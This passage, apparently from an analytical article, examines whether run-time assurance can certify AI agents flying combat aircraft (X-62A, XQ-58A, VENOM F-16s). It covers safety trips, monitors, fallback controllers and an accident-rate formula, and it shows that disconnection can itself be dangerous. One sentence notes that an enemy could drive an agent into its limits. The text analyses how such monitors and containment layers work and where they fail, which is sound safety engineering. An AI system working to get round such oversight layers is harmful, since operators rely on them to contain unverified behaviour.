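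The other safeguards are harder to assure. A collision filter's guarantee depends on how accurately the filter models the aircraft. An air force assures its pilots, another safeguard, through selection, training and examination. Hobbs and colleagues also want designers to set acceptable rates for missed dangers and false alarms, since no safeguard is perfect. The Air Force has published neither rate for the X-62A.

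If some future aircraft did satisfy all four premises, though, an authority could reasonably certify that aircraft with its limits, monitors and fallback, and treat the agent as an unverified part. This would be useful because developers could replace the agent without starting again. But it would not certify the agent, and nobody could move the agent to an aircraft without those safeguards and claim that it was still safe.

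### Safe and useless

An agent that tripped the safeguards in every engagement would satisfy the containment argument, even though it would never finish a fight. Each time, the safeguards would detect the problem and the pilot would fly home.

Certification depends on a design's intended use, so an authority would have to ask whether the agent can do its job within the limits. Even fairly rare disconnections can make an agent much less likely to complete a series of engagements. If it has a 5% chance of being disconnected in each engagement, and the engagements are independent, it has a 60% chance of completing ten in a row. If the chance of disconnection is 20%, the chance of completing ten falls to 11%.

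In military flying, failure is also hard to separate from danger. Hobbs and colleagues count unmet mission goals as accidents, alongside deaths and damaged aircraft. An aircraft that drops out of a fight may leave others without protection.

Singletary and colleagues developed Guardrails partly because of this problem. They argue that conservative safety trips may no longer suffice for machines that must perform near their limits. However, an agent that needed constant correction from Guardrails might still fly badly, and the filter would give no assurance that it could win a fight or complete a mission.

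### When disconnection is dangerous

The containment argument also depends on the aircraft being safer once the agent is off. On the X-62A it usually is, because a qualified pilot takes over with room to recover.

Disconnecting the agent may not be safe in close formation. Suppose two jets are flying side by side, 100 feet apart, in a level 2 g turn, with the agent flying the inside jet. If a disconnection makes that jet stop turning at once, the other jet keeps turning towards it, and they meet in about 1.9 seconds. The crews would have slightly longer in practice because a real aircraft takes a moment to roll level. A faulty sensor could trigger the disconnection even if the agent had been flying well.

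The accident formula for a contained agent can include this risk. As before, let *q* be the chance per flight that the agent makes an error that would cause an accident if nothing intervened, and *s* the share of those errors that the safeguards catch. Let *f* be the chance of a needless disconnection, and *c* the chance that a disconnection itself leads to an accident. If these events are rare, the chance of an accident is roughly

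*q*(1 − *s*) + (*qs* + *f*)*c*.

Suppose that the agent makes such an error on one flight in a thousand, that the safeguards catch 99% of them, and that a needless disconnection occurs on one flight in fifty:

| Chance that a disconnection causes an accident | Accidents per 100,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 22 |
| 5% | 106 |
| No safeguards at all | 100 |

With these figures, the safeguards do more harm than good once *c* rises above 4.7%, which is also the share of disconnections that are genuine. In general, disconnecting an agent reduces accidents only if *c* is smaller than the share of disconnections that prevent one. A low rate of false alarms therefore improves safety, as well as being convenient for the testers.

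Combat makes *c* larger, because an aircraft that suddenly flies predictably is an easy target. An enemy who knew the limits could try to drive an agent into them. Holding the aircraft steady and handing it to a pilot is a reasonable fallback over Edwards but could be a poor one in combat.

A better fallback would keep its place in the formation or continue to evade, but it would be more complicated and so harder to verify, which weakens the fourth premise. Other designs try to make disconnections less frequent. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier system, Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary switching. In the paper's own design, the learned and verified parts cooperate more closely to interpret sensor data. This could help, but engineers would have to show that a fault in one part couldn't spread to the other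 through the new connection.

### What testers, researchers and certifiers want

The Test Pilot School's leaders mostly present containment as a way to learn about agents. Valpiani told Prince that machine learning needs a more robust safety environment before anyone can be certain it is usable in less controlled settings. On this view, flying on the X-62A prepares agents for a later judgement but does not replace that judgement.

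Valpiani also called dogfighting "inherently very dangerous", which is hard to reconcile with the reassurance that the crew is never really at risk. That reassurance applies much better to loss of control than to a nose-to-nose pass. In the U.S. Air Force announcement of the dogfights, Gray, the school's chief test pilot, claimed more broadly that every lesson from ACE applies to every task anyone could give an autonomous system. That is plausible for lessons about how to organise tests, but it can't be true of the safety evidence, much of which concerns one aircraft's limits.

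Of the researchers who work on run-time assurance, Singletary and colleagues come closest to endorsing the full argument. They write that adding Guardrails as a module lets developers of ground vehicles, legged robots and similar machines test and deploy new algorithms "without additional safety risks". This is true only if the model behind the guarantee is good enough.

Hobbs and colleagues are more cautious. They turn to run-time assurance because conventional verification of an autonomous controller could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. (The study they cite for this is about self-driving cars and counts miles.) But they limit their analysis to a proof-of-concept flight, which they say covers only part of what an operational system would require. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats run-time assurance as a way to use earlier evidence.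 Engineers still have to establish the safe envelope and verify the backup controller before the system operates.

Certification specialists want evidence about the learned component too. *GURU* reports that guidance from the European and US aviation regulators and a standard being developed by the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE place such components in a lifecycle with independent verification. For a dogfighting agent, this might mean stating how it should behave near another aircraft, checking that its training covered those situations, and measuring its performance in cases its developers had not seen. The statistical guarantees proposed in the 2023 paper on vision-based landing would be evidence of this kind.

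Both sides accept monitors and disagree only about how much evidence about the network is still necessary when a good monitor is present. A sensible answer would depend on the hazard. On the X-62A, the safety trips and recovery margin make the agent's own reliability almost irrelevant to loss of control. Avoiding a collision in a dogfight depends much more on the agent, so an authority would have good reason to ask for evidence about it.

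### Three aircraft, three sets of safeguards

Later and parallel projects show which of the X-62A's safeguards carry over to other flights:

| Project | In place of the VSS | In place of the safety pilot | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQ-58A, July 2023 | A "multi-layer safety framework" | Nobody aboard | What the layers were, and who could intervene from the ground |
| VENOM F-16s, 2026 | The F-16's standard core software and a new autonomy kit | A pilot with a switch | Whether the kit has automatic trips or a smaller envelope |
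| HAVE HOLIDAYS, April 2026 | Nothing, since it used the X-62A; extra safety rules for the agent | Nothing; a crew was apparently aboard | What the rules were, and whether they ever intervened |

On 25 July 2023, agents from AACO, the separate program that had shared the X-62A with ACE, flew an uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie jet for three hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the flight had shown that the safety framework worked. The framework's layers might have included limits on the agents' commands, a geofence, a conventional autopilot and a way to end the flight from the ground, but this is a guess based on other systems.

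Some of the containment argument is easier to satisfy with the XQ-58, because losing the aircraft would be expensive but wouldn't kill a crew. The War Zone's *XQ-58 Valkyrie Solves Air Combat ‘Challenge Problem’ While Under AI Control* reports that the flight took place on ranges over the Gulf of Mexico. A fallback that put the jet into the sea might therefore have been acceptable, which it never could be on the X-62A.

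Other aircraft are harder to detect when nobody is looking out of the cockpit. This mattered on the Valkyrie's flight because a crewed F-15E flew in formation with it, as a U.S. Air Force photograph shows. The F-15E's crew could watch the drone and move away, much as the F-16's pilot could in ACE. Nobody has said what else would have prevented a collision.

The algorithms had already made ten flights on the X-62A. Those flights could show how well AACO's simulations predicted real flying, but the trips and safety pilots that had protected the X-62A did not carry over to the Valkyrie. It needed its own safeguards, and the Air Force would have needed separate evidence that they worked.

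The VENOM F-16s come from the standard fleet and keep a pilot aboard, with a switch between human and AI control. In DARPA's July 2026 announcement, Valpiani, by then a DARPA program manager, said the team had automated the jet's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* describes a solo test pilot taxiing out, so at least some VENOM flights have one person aboard, whereas the X-62A usually had two.

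Keeping the core software helps with the fourth premise because that software has flown on a whole fleet, while the VSS has mainly flown on one F-16. The autonomy kit has no such history, and it includes new equipment such as an automatic throttle. If all six VENOM aircraft carry the same kit, they may share any design fault in it.

*Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* (King, April 2025) described plans to test the kit in an F-16 simulator. Engineers wanted to confirm that no command from the agent could injure the pilot, break the aircraft or take it outside its flight envelope. These tests apply the containment argument, since they check which commands the aircraft will accept and not whether the agent chooses well. The project has since moved on to flight, but the Air Force has not published the simulator results.

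It is also unclear how much room a VENOM pilot has to recover. The VSS disconnects an agent well inside the F-16's envelope. If VENOM relies on the F-16's normal limits, its pilot might have to take over much closer to the edge of that envelope. The kit may have a tighter envelope of its own, but the public accounts describe only the switch.

DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test teams of agents in combat beyond visual range. The jets will often be further apart than in a dogfight, which should reduce the danger of colliding with an opponent. But pilots will not be able to see the opponent, so they will have to judge the agents' decisions from displays and sensors. Valpiani said in the same announcement that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

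The HAVE HOLIDAYS project flew on the X-62A itself, so the VSS presumably stayed in place. A photograph in Kohler's article shows, according to the Air Force's caption, a squadron commander and a flight test engineer after a mission on 29 April 2026, which suggests that both were aboard. The project's safety rules were therefore probably an extra layer inside the existing safeguards.

If the user-set limits can include airspace boundaries or minimum distances from other aircraft, they could cover dangers that the known VSS trips miss. Flying another developer's agent is also a useful test of containment, because safeguards that are independent of the agent should work equally well whoever built it.

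Kohler includes the agent and the rules among the technologies that the team integrated into one of the X-62A's computers. If both ran on that computer, a single fault might have disabled them together, unless the designers had kept them separate. The VSS could still have caught some of the consequences, but an aircraft without a VSS would have to rely on the rules alone.

Letting users change the limits also adds a source of error, because they may enter the wrong ones. Hobbs and colleagues expected the crew of Have Leash to update the geofence in flight as conditions on the range changed. They decided that the interface should check each new boundary before the filter received it, and that the safety pilot should be flying when the change took effect. Kohler doesn't say whether HAVE HOLIDAYS had a similar check.
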